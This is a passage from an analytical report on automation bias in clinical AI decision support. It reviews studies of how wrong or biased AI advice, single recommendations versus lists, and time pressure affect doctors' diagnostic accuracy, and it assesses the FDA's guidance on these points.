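Premature closure in software occasionally happens because the system lacks time to examine all the information, though the FDA's warning concerns the clinician's time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists the delay from long chains of reasoning among the problems that models cause in clinical work. A developer who wants an answer within two seconds may limit how much the model reasons first.

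But computing time does not explain most of the results above. In Fang and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini did better when the question came last, even though it had the same information and no faster computer. In the script concordance tests, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored lower than GPT-4o. Cost is not usually a reason to stop early either. Nori and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests.

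Some models can also read only a limited amount of text, which is why Hager and colleagues had to summarise information for theirs. A program with such a limit may miss part of a long record even when it has plenty of time, so the developer would need to change how much it can read or how it selects the text.

### When the data are late or missing

A more common limit in a hospital is that the data have not arrived. If a doctor runs a diagnostic program at 10:00 and the laboratory reports the patient's blood test at 10:50, even a faster program could not include that result in its 10:00 answer. A sepsis alert has the same limit if it runs before the relevant tests are back.

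The program also has to interpret empty fields, which may mean that nobody ordered the test, that the laboratory is still working on it or that nobody entered the result. If the program treats all three as a normal result, it counts evidence it does not have. The doctor may know that a sample is still in the laboratory, but the screen may not show that the program treated the pending result as normal.

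Some information never enters the record. In one of Nori and colleagues' cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel version asked about hand sanitiser, and the patient admitted drinking it. The panel then confirmed the diagnosis with targeted tests, for a total of $795. o3 could not have found out about the hand sanitiser by spending longer on the information it already had.

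These experiments cannot show how often a pending result leads to a premature diagnosis on a real ward. In Nori and colleagues' exercises, the model received each result as soon as it requested it, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not account for delays. Hager and colleagues kept only the first result of each laboratory test, so their models had no data on how values changed during the stay.

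A developer can still reduce the risk by marking a result as pending and running the program again when the result arrives. Zeng and Zhang's findings suggest that the second run should use the current data but not the program's earlier estimate, at least for models like theirs.

### A narrow output and a hurried reader

The classifier example shows how software's early choice of one answer and automation bias can combine. Suppose the classifier accurately calculates a 48% chance of pneumonia and a 45% chance of a clot for each of 100 patients. All 100 doctors see "pneumonia", but 45 of the patients have a clot.

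Suppose doctors in a quiet clinic look beyond the label for 80% of patients and find the clot whenever they look. They would then miss 9 of the 45 clots. If doctors in a crowded emergency department look beyond the label for only 40% of patients, they would miss 27. The software gives the same output in both places, and the extra 18 missed clots come from the doctors' lack of time. Displaying the 45% might prompt more of them to look.

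A doctor in a hurry may also act on the model's first answer, which will be weaker than its later one if the model behaves as GPT-5-mini did in Fang and colleagues' test. By the time the software corrects itself, the doctor may have started treatment and moved to another patient.

If a doctor accepts the software's mistake, the mistake can then return to the software through the patient's record. For example, the doctor enters "pneumonia" in the record, and the next day the program treats it as an established diagnosis. If the program suggests pneumonia again, the doctor may take this as confirmation, although the program is partly repeating its own earlier answer.

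## How often do wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors?

No single rate describes how often wrong advice misleads doctors, because researchers have studied different tasks and counted errors differently. In 2012, reviewers pooled four medical trials and found that incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Newer experiments also show harm from wrong advice. In other recent experiments, however, doctors gained little from software that performed well, in at least one case partly because they gave its advice too little weight.

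### The baseline from 2012

The 26% figure comes from *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012). The review covered several fields, with a focus on health care, and included 74 of the 13,821 papers found in the search. Most of this research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but the reviewers warned that people often overlook the new errors it can introduce.

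*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, gives the counts from the four trials. Clinicians who received incorrect advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427, or 54.1%. Clinicians without advice made the wrong decision 172 times out of 407, or 42.3%, so these were hard cases. Incorrect advice added about 12 wrong decisions per 100, and the gap in the individual trials ranged from about 8 to 17.

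Four papers in the review reported how often clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing incorrect advice. The rate ranged from 6% to 11% of cases. This rate depends on which cases the researchers counted, so it can look much milder than the trial results. For example, if clinicians make this switch in 8% of all cases and the software is wrong in 30%, they abandon a right answer in more than a quarter of the cases where the software is wrong.

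Readers of the older studies usually cannot do this conversion. Goddard found that very few medical studies stated how often the software was right. She also found that automation bias was often incidental to a study's main purpose, so the raw data might contain relevant numbers that nobody analysed.

### A model with a consistent bias

Later researchers introduced the errors themselves, which let them control what the clinicians saw. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a model with a systematic bias, meaning its errors followed a pattern. For example, such a model might overestimate the chance of pneumonia in every elderly patient.

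The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two of the cases came without AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

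Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions from a standard AI model, shown with explanations, raised doctors' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The loss was more than twice the gain. If both effects carried over to a hospital, the software would lower average accuracy once its predictions were biased for more than about 28% of patients. That threshold is rough, because the gain was measured in clinicians who saw explanations and the loss in clinicians who did not. Even if the hospital's average accuracy rose, diagnosis could get worse for some patients, such as the elderly if the model were biased only against them.

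The measured harm also depends on the comparison group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tests whether doctors with AI training are vulnerable when they can choose whether to use a language model. It compares doctors who receive erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive error-free ones, so any gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. In Jabbour's trial, the same comparison would give a gap of about 16 points, although the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by only 11.3 points relative to working alone.

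### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Doctors in Jabbour's trial had no way to learn that the model was biased. In practice, doctors see which patients recover and which get worse, so they might notice when the software is repeatedly wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people in total who said they worked as doctors.

Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient had recovered. The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

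In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. On average, they left about ten more patients untreated in the less sensitive group than in the highly sensitive group. At these recovery rates, treating those ten would have led to about five more recoveries.

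Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their average rating was 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. They therefore overestimated the drug's effectiveness for the highly sensitive patients, for whom the AI had suggested it would work well. Their rating was nearly correct for the others, whom they had undertreated.

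The drug in the second experiment had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The 118 doctors gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The doctors' treatment choices limited what they could learn. To discover that a drug does nothing, a doctor has to see what happens without it, and on average they left only six or seven of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated. But this can't explain the whole error. The doctors treated about 11 of the less sensitive patients and left about 19 untreated. The two groups recovered at similar rates, yet the doctors still judged the drug moderately effective.

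Automation bias explains only part of the error. Even without AI, people often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group of doctors who saw no labels, so their study cannot show how highly doctors would have rated the drug without them. The effect of the labels is the difference between the ratings for the two groups of patients, about 20 points.

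The experiments also don't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Doctors might have trusted the same labels from a laboratory or a senior colleague. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a comparison of this sort from a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians assessed written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a piece of diagnostic evidence. The evidence was always equally accurate, but some physicians received it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a dipstick test, which they commonly use.

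### When doctors underuse good advice

Medical researchers have studied the opposite error, clinicians' failure to use decision support, for longer than they have studied over-reliance on it. Goddard found that they had also studied it far more deliberately. A hospital that worries only about automation bias might train its doctors to resist the software, even though some may already resist it too much.

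In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient, which the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI predictions did not improve it on average.

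The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. The second mistake is easier to see with odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent once the true diagnosis is known, they combine like this:

final odds = initial odds × strength of own reading × strength of AI prediction

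Suppose a patient's odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4, or 20%. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI also reports pneumonia, and its report alone would multiply the odds by four. A radiologist who treats the shadow and the report as independent evidence arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the report is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 50%.

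Suppose the radiologist also gives the AI less weight than its accuracy deserves, so that its report only doubles her odds, to 2 to 1, or 67%. She is still too confident, because her reading and the AI's are based on the same shadow. Telling her to trust the AI more would make this estimate worse.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an average effect near zero, because the predictions could have helped some patients and harmed others, and a hospital might be able to keep the benefit and reduce the harm. Still, the conclusion challenges the common assumption that a doctor and an AI together must do better than either alone.

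Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform doctors only by sometimes contradicting them, and that doctors do not know what to do when it does. In the invented example from the start, the AI was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and the doctor in the other 80, but a doctor cannot tell from the disagreement alone who is right.

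### A language model that did better alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which good software barely helped doctors. Fifty US doctors, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training, each had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. The other half had only the usual resources.

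The doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 may have raised scores modestly or lowered them slightly.

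The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 without a doctor, and its median score was 92%. In a formal comparison, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had no access to it. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model answered only six cases, three times each. The researchers did not report the same comparison with the doctors who used GPT-4, although those doctors' median was also 16 points below the model's.

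The trial did not measure whether the doctors saw good advice and rejected it. The researchers had refined their prompt before giving it to the model, while the doctors wrote their own with no training from the researchers. More than half of all participants used such tools less than once a month or had never used them. Some doctors may have asked narrow questions and received less useful answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting could explain part of the gap.

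The scoring may also have favoured the model. A doctor short of time might write down two findings and move on, while a language model can easily fill in every part of the form. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a correct answer, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, which includes no difference. Under-reliance is therefore one plausible explanation for Goh's result. Agarwal and colleagues found more direct evidence of it among radiologists.

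### Which error dominates

Experiments differ on whether doctors rely on AI too much or too little, partly because of how the experiments are designed. Researchers studying automation bias plant wrong advice, which gives doctors many chances to over-rely. Goh and colleagues used a model that scored 92%, so doctors had few chances to be misled by it.

The software's accuracy can therefore decide which error causes more harm, even if the doctor's habits stay the same. The doctor in the invented example is right about 80% of patients when working alone, abandons half of her right answers after wrong advice and rejects a quarter of the right advice that would have corrected her. This table shows how many of 1,000 patients each habit would harm:

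| The AI is right about | Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of patients | 8 | 49 |
| 90% of patients | 40 | 45 |
| 70% of patients | 120 | 35 |

This doctor's larger problem is rejecting correct suggestions when she uses the best software and accepting wrong ones when she uses the worst. A hospital that measured only one of these errors could easily give her the wrong training.

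Doctors in practice may become more careful when their software is often wrong. Goddard set the software in her prescribing experiment to be right 70% of the time because an earlier aviation study had suggested that people become more vigilant below that level. If so, mediocre software may mislead people more than poor software does, because people are less vigilant when it is usually right. But the threshold came from one study outside medicine, and doctors have to discover the errors before they become more careful.

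Confidence probably matters too. After reviewing the evidence, Goddard suggested that doctors with high trust in the software and low confidence in their own judgement are more likely to accept bad advice, while doctors with the opposite profile are more likely to reject good advice. But in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither the doctors' ratings of the AI's reliability nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how strongly they followed its labels. The researchers suggest that unconscious attitudes may have had more influence, but they did not measure them.

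Experience seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review from 2026, describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones, though still often. In Vinas and colleagues' study, doctors behaved much like the members of the public whom the same team had tested earlier. The disease was invented, so the doctors' knowledge of real diseases didn't help, and they had only the labels and the recoveries to go on. This result fits the idea that expertise protects doctors by giving them something to compare with the advice.

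Training may encourage doctors to defer in some settings. Vinas and colleagues note that general practitioners learn to follow tested classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This is usually sensible, because a protocol is based on far more patients than one doctor sees. Doctors with research training might be quicker to question a label, but the experiments did not test this.

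According to Goddard, difficult cases, heavy workloads and time pressure also make doctors rely more on the software. When a case is hard, a doctor has less reason to prefer their own answer, so they are more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. A harder task can therefore increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance at the same time. Language models may add to this reliance because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion* treats this as a plausible concern but reports no study that tested it directly.

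### What vignettes cannot show

Almost all of these figures come from vignettes or simulations, so they don't measure how often AI misleads doctors in a clinic. Researchers choose how often the software is wrong, and they usually set a high rate to get enough errors to study. In the mammography experiment, suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese study of 22 doctors in which the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in eight of 16 cases. A hospital would be unlikely to keep software that failed this often.

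In a vignette, someone has also already interviewed the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. Goh and colleagues warn that their cases do not test whether a doctor can gather information, and that GPT-4's high score does not justify letting it diagnose patients without a doctor. Vinas and colleagues gave their participants even less, with no medical history, no other illnesses and only two possible decisions. A doctor seeing a real patient might have noticed something that contradicted the label.

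It is unclear whether vignettes exaggerate or understate automation bias. They may exaggerate it because no patient suffers if the participant is wrong, no colleague questions the decision, and the participant may assume that researchers would not supply a faulty tool. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether their AI had been validated, and think that participants probably assumed it had been. Vignettes may also understate the bias because participants have uninterrupted time, know that someone will score their answers, and have no other patients waiting.

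Most experiments also last a single session. A doctor who uses the same program for a year might learn where it fails, or might stop checking it because it is usually right. A wrong diagnosis in an experiment would not always lead to harm on a ward, where a nurse may question the treatment or a later test may reveal the mistake, although the right treatment could still be delayed.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a 2026 experiment that makes the simulation more realistic by having doctors speak to a patient played by a language model. The patient answers only what the doctor asks and does not volunteer a diagnosis, so the doctor has to find the relevant facts. The researchers expected the AI copilot to improve doctors' accuracy and also to make them more likely to submit its wrong suggestions. The experiment still differs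 from ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and measured doctors' performance without real patients whose health could suffer.

Researchers can study errors in ordinary practice, such as the prescriptions that resulted from the false readings of atrial fibrillation described at the start, but these studies are hard to run. Goddard considered recording doctors' prescribing screens and checking their decisions against the correct answers. She chose a simulation because a field study could have disrupted patient care, needed technical expertise she did not have and required many general practices to take part. She also could not calculate how many practices she would need, because little was known about how often the software was wrong. If a program gives wrong advice in one case out of 100 and doctors follow it half the time, researchers would need to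 examine about 20,000 decisions to find 100 such errors. They would also have to determine the right answer in each case without relying on the doctor or the software.

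## Is one recommendation riskier than a list of options?

The FDA's 2022 warning about single recommendations is plausible but rests on little evidence. The agency said that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without weighing other information. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a transcript of the 2022 text, shows that the agency supported this claim with a single footnote. The footnote cites a six-page conference paper from 2004 by the engineer Mary Cummings, "Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems".

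### The paper behind the warning

As its title suggests, the paper is about urgent decisions. Cummings (2006) cites it in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* for the point that automation bias is a particular problem when a decision involves many possibilities and little time, as in emergency path planning. This point supports the FDA's statement about urgency better than its statement about single answers, and the agency now cites the paper for the statement about urgency.

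The 2006 article describes two experiments on automation bias, both with simulated flying tasks. In the first, 39 of 40 people followed wrong directions from an automated aid. These numbers match those from Skitka's student experiment. Cummings overstates the result by writing that these people "almost always" followed the wrong directions, since the students followed about 65% of them on average. The second experiment tested whether people make fewer errors when they have to justify their decisions. Neither experiment was designed to compare one option with several, or a short deadline with a long one.

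The article's main medical example is an accident, not an experiment. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients lethal doses. A technician could correct a mistyped setting so that the screen looked right, then start the treatment without knowing that the dose was lethal. The machine didn't make recommendations, so we can learn little from the accident about how doctors respond to advice.

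The 2004 paper's aviation setting is a bigger limitation than its age. Its age matters less because clinicians in newer trials, such as Jabbour's, also did worse after wrong advice. The setting matters more because a pilot can compare two routes by fuel and arrival time on one screen, while a doctor may need another test to compare two diagnoses. Even a new hospital study would support the 2022 claim only if it compared one recommendation with several.

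### The levels of automation

Cummings's argument builds on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced in 1978. In its best-known form it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out.
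7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It acts without involving the person at all.

The FDA's distinction between a list and a single output falls between levels 3 and 4. Some of the worst failures come from higher levels. Cummings describes the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. In the Iraq war, the Patriot shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing the crews. It was operating at level 6, whereas a hospital program that recommends an antibiotic and waits for a doctor to prescribe it is at level 4.

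The scale ranks designs but does not measure how much riskier each level is than the one before. It does not show that risk rises sharply when a program goes from three options to one; establishing that would require testing with people.

### Thirty pilots and a storm

The flight-planning experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, comes closer to the question. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each worked through four cases in which bad weather lay on the planned route. The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of a planning program:

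- In the sketching version, the pilot drew possible routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time for each.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had all these tools, but the computer also displayed one suggested route at the start.

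The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, which the researchers chose because the automatic suggestion was poor. The suggested route passed to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, and a western route was better. The program didn't account for the risk of the storms merging because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. This fits the FDA's warning, but the groups were small. If the automatic and sketching versions had the same effect on pilots' choices, a gap at least as large as the one between those two groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these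 choices.

A single suggestion also helped some pilots. In the second case, strong headwinds made a southern detour slower, and the computer suggested going north. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, but four in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the wind map.

Layton and colleagues also recorded how many pilots worked out more than one kind of route, such as one north of the storm and one south of it. This allows a direct test of the FDA's explanation that a single answer discourages people from considering others.

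| Pilots, out of 10, who worked out more than one kind of route | Sketching | On request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The explanation fits the first two cases but not the last two, in which the pilots who saw a suggestion at the start explored more than the others. In the third case, where the suggestion was dangerous, nine of the ten worked out an alternative, but four still chose the computer's route. The difference in exploration was statistically significant in the first and third cases but not in the fourth.

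### Why looking at alternatives wasn't enough

The pilots' comments as they worked help explain the third case. Several pilots in the automatic group looked at the computer's eastern route, then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and they went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

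These pilots already had two options, so a short list might not have helped them. They ruled out one option because of a single fault and accepted the other without checking it for faults. A doctor choosing between two drugs could do the same, rejecting one because it causes nausea and prescribing the other without checking whether it is safe for the patient's kidneys.

In the first case, the sketching group was more cautious for a different reason. These pilots had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the next leg came to the storm. Many then allowed for the storm moving and flew further north. Most pilots with a computer route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Building the route led to the extra caution, and a doctor who only picks from a finished list doesn't do that work.

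But doing the work by hand did not always protect the pilots. In the third case, one pilot in the sketching group drew the dangerous eastern route himself, and another went so far around the storm that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Layton and colleagues concluded that advising designers to avoid excessive automation is too simple, and that the label "overreliance" is too shallow to guide a design.

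They proposed that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm. Having to choose might make pilots look at the weather data and ask which route is better if the forecast is wrong. They did not test this, and warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's set of routes and miss a better one outside it. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, which did not test a list either.

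The fourth case supports lists for a reason unrelated to bias. The northern route was slightly quicker, while the southern one kept further from a storm moving north-east. Pilots disagreed about which was better, and the researchers saw no objective way to settle it. A program that displays only the quicker route makes that choice for the pilot. In medicine, a program that recommends surgery for back pain may likewise hide that physiotherapy is a reasonable choice for a patient who would accept a slower recovery.

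### Prediction sets

A list with a fixed length can be too long or too short. If software must always show three diagnoses, it has to add two unlikely ones when the answer is nearly certain, and it leaves out good candidates when five are plausible. A prediction set is a set of answers built to contain the right one in a stated share of cases, such as 90%, and it avoids this problem by varying in length.

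A developer could build one for the classifier described earlier:

1. The developer runs the classifier on 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whose records played no part in training it.
2. For each patient, the developer notes the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
3. The developer finds the cut-off that 900 of these 1,000 probabilities reach. Suppose it is 12%.
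4. For each new patient, the software displays every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

The software gave the breathless patient a 48% probability of pneumonia, 45% of a clot and 7% of heart failure, so the doctor would see pneumonia and a clot listed. If the probability of pneumonia were 98%, the doctor would see only pneumonia. The length of the list therefore gives the doctor some indication of how uncertain the software's diagnosis is.

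The 90% rate is an average, and it holds only if new patients resemble the old ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. The set could contain the right answer for 874 of the 950 others (92%) but only 26 of the 50 (52%), and the overall rate would still be 90%. Like the classifier's single label, the set doesn't reflect how dangerous each condition is, so it would leave out a clot whose probability is 10%.

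### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that software give the evidence for and against each hypothesis, including ones the doctor suggests, instead of recommending an answer. This addresses the pilots' mistake in the third case more directly than a list does, because a doctor would see the evidence against the favoured hypothesis as well as against the alternatives.

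It would work only if the software had evidence of those faults. The flight planner could not have warned that the forecast might be wrong, because it treated the forecast as certain. It might have listed turbulence as evidence against the western route and nothing against the eastern one, which would have made the pilots' mistake more likely.

The medical trials described earlier do not settle whether such displays help, because none of them compared the same advice presented as a single answer and as a list. The answer form in Goh's trial was similar to Miller's format, but doctors filled it in whether or not they had GPT-4, so the trial cannot show what effect the form had.

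### The case against lists

A list can mislead in some of the same ways as a single answer. Language models usually rank the diagnoses they list. A doctor may anchor on the first as firmly as if it were the only one, and a doctor in a hurry may not read the others.

A list may also omit the right answer, as half of the AI's lists did in the Japanese study described earlier. A doctor who sees one diagnosis knows there are others, but a list of five can look complete, so the doctor may be less likely to think of a sixth.

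Third, adding options gives a doctor more ways to be wrong. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022), the law firm Sidley's response to the 2022 guidance, argued that listing unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. Suppose a program adds a disease that 1% of patients have, and the doctor orders a test that finds every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, the test would find the 10 who have the disease and give false positives to about 50 who don't. The test may be worthwhile for a deadly disease with a simple cure, but not for a mild one that needs a biopsy to confirm.

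This invented example combines all three problems. A program's first answer is right for 70 of 100 patients, and the right answer is lower on its list for another 20. One group of doctors sees only the first answer, and another sees the whole list.

| Where the right answer is | Patients | Wrong diagnoses with one answer shown | Wrong diagnoses with the list shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 0 | 5 |
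| Lower on the list | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Not on the list | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 22 |

The list helps the 20 patients it is meant to help, because some of their doctors choose the right answer when they see it there. But it leads a few doctors to abandon a correct first answer and discourages others from looking beyond the list, so it causes more errors in total. If no doctor abandoned a correct first answer, the list would do slightly better, with 17 errors against 18. An experiment that included only cases with the right answer on the list would overstate the benefit of lists.

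### What this means for the 2026 policy

The FDA had reason to drop its claim about single outputs, because little evidence supported it. But without that claim, it is harder to defend a rule that still favours a prioritised list over a specific output, even if most doctors would take the first item.

A list of options can still amount to a single recommendation. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software identifies which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help a patient most, then lists the drugs in that class. The doctor sees several drugs but no alternative to the class the software chose.

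The rule may be based more on the wording of the law than on psychology. According to Covington, the FDA in 2022 appeared to give significant weight to the plural "recommendations" in the Cures Act. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports that critics complained developers had to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines clearly favoured one option. Sidley adds that in an October 2022 webinar, the FDA counted advice to "do nothing" as a specific recommendation. A program that found no reason for further treatment would still have had to list treatment options.

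Enforcement discretion removes that problem when only one option is clinically appropriate. But a developer can be wrong about this, as the flight planner's designers were. Their program found the shortest route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, so the eastern route met its criteria. A program could similarly present one antibiotic as the only suitable choice because it has no data on which local bacteria resist that drug. The policy is therefore safer when a published guideline, rather than the software, has already narrowed the choice to one treatment.

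The flight-planning results also weaken the argument that Criterion 4 will protect patients. Some pilots did not compare the two routes properly even though they had access to the weather data and an alternative route.

In the FDA's example, software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", much as a prediction set would. A developer could support that judgement by reporting how often patients had a different disease when the software showed a single diagnosis. A rate of one in 500 might justify leaving out the alternatives, but one in ten would not. The FDA does not ask for this figure or set a threshold, but a developer could include the figure in the study results that the agency already recommends disclosing.

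## Does lack of time make automation bias worse?

People in a hurry tend to rely more on automated advice, but there is little evidence that wrong advice then misleads them more often. The FDA claims that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. To test this, researchers need to give people the same task and software and change only the time available. Comparing an emergency department with a quiet clinic would not be enough, because the patients, staff and software differ too.

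### Why a deadline cuts checking first

A doctor can accept a suggestion in a second, but checking it may mean opening the patient's record, finding a blood test and comparing it with the advice. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues list three ways people cope with a deadline: they work faster, concentrate on part of the information, or skip some of it. People tend to drop whatever seems least important first, and if a program is usually right, checking it can seem like that part of the job.

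An invented example shows how much this could matter:

errors missed = AI errors × (1 − share checked × share caught when checked)

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and doctors catch 80% of the errors they check. Doctors with enough time check 70 and catch 56, so they miss 44 of the 100. Doctors with a deadline check 30 and catch 24, so they miss 76. The doctors with a deadline miss 32 more errors, even though the AI is just as accurate and they are just as skilled.

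A deadline may also make the remaining checks worse. If the hurried doctors catch only half of the errors they examine, they miss 85.

Skipping checks can seem reasonable to a doctor with a full waiting room, because the time spent checking is easier to notice than a missed error. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 100 and a doctor who checks every case catches 80% of the errors, the doctor will catch one error in every 125 checks on average. At a minute per check, that is more than two hours of work for each error caught.

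### Missile planners with 90 seconds left

Boussemart's team, which included Mary Cummings, tested whether people use automation more when time is short. Sixteen people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles to missions in a simulation. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan. Each person completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

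The odds of asking the computer for a plan were twice as high in the scenario with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or that the extra help made up for the lost time.

This is evidence that people used the automation more, but not that they over-relied on it. The computer's plans were usually not the best available. But they always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, so nobody could make a commission error by accepting a plan that broke one. The person who did best under pressure asked for the computer's plan and then changed two of its assignments.

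The design also leaves another explanation open, because the new orders both shortened the time and gave people a second plan to make, which was another occasion to ask for help. A scenario with the same new orders and plenty of time would have separated the two effects.

### Pathologists and a countdown

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is closer to medicine and includes wrong advice. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

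An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. The researchers could therefore measure how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how far off those wrong answers were.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
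| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 answers | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

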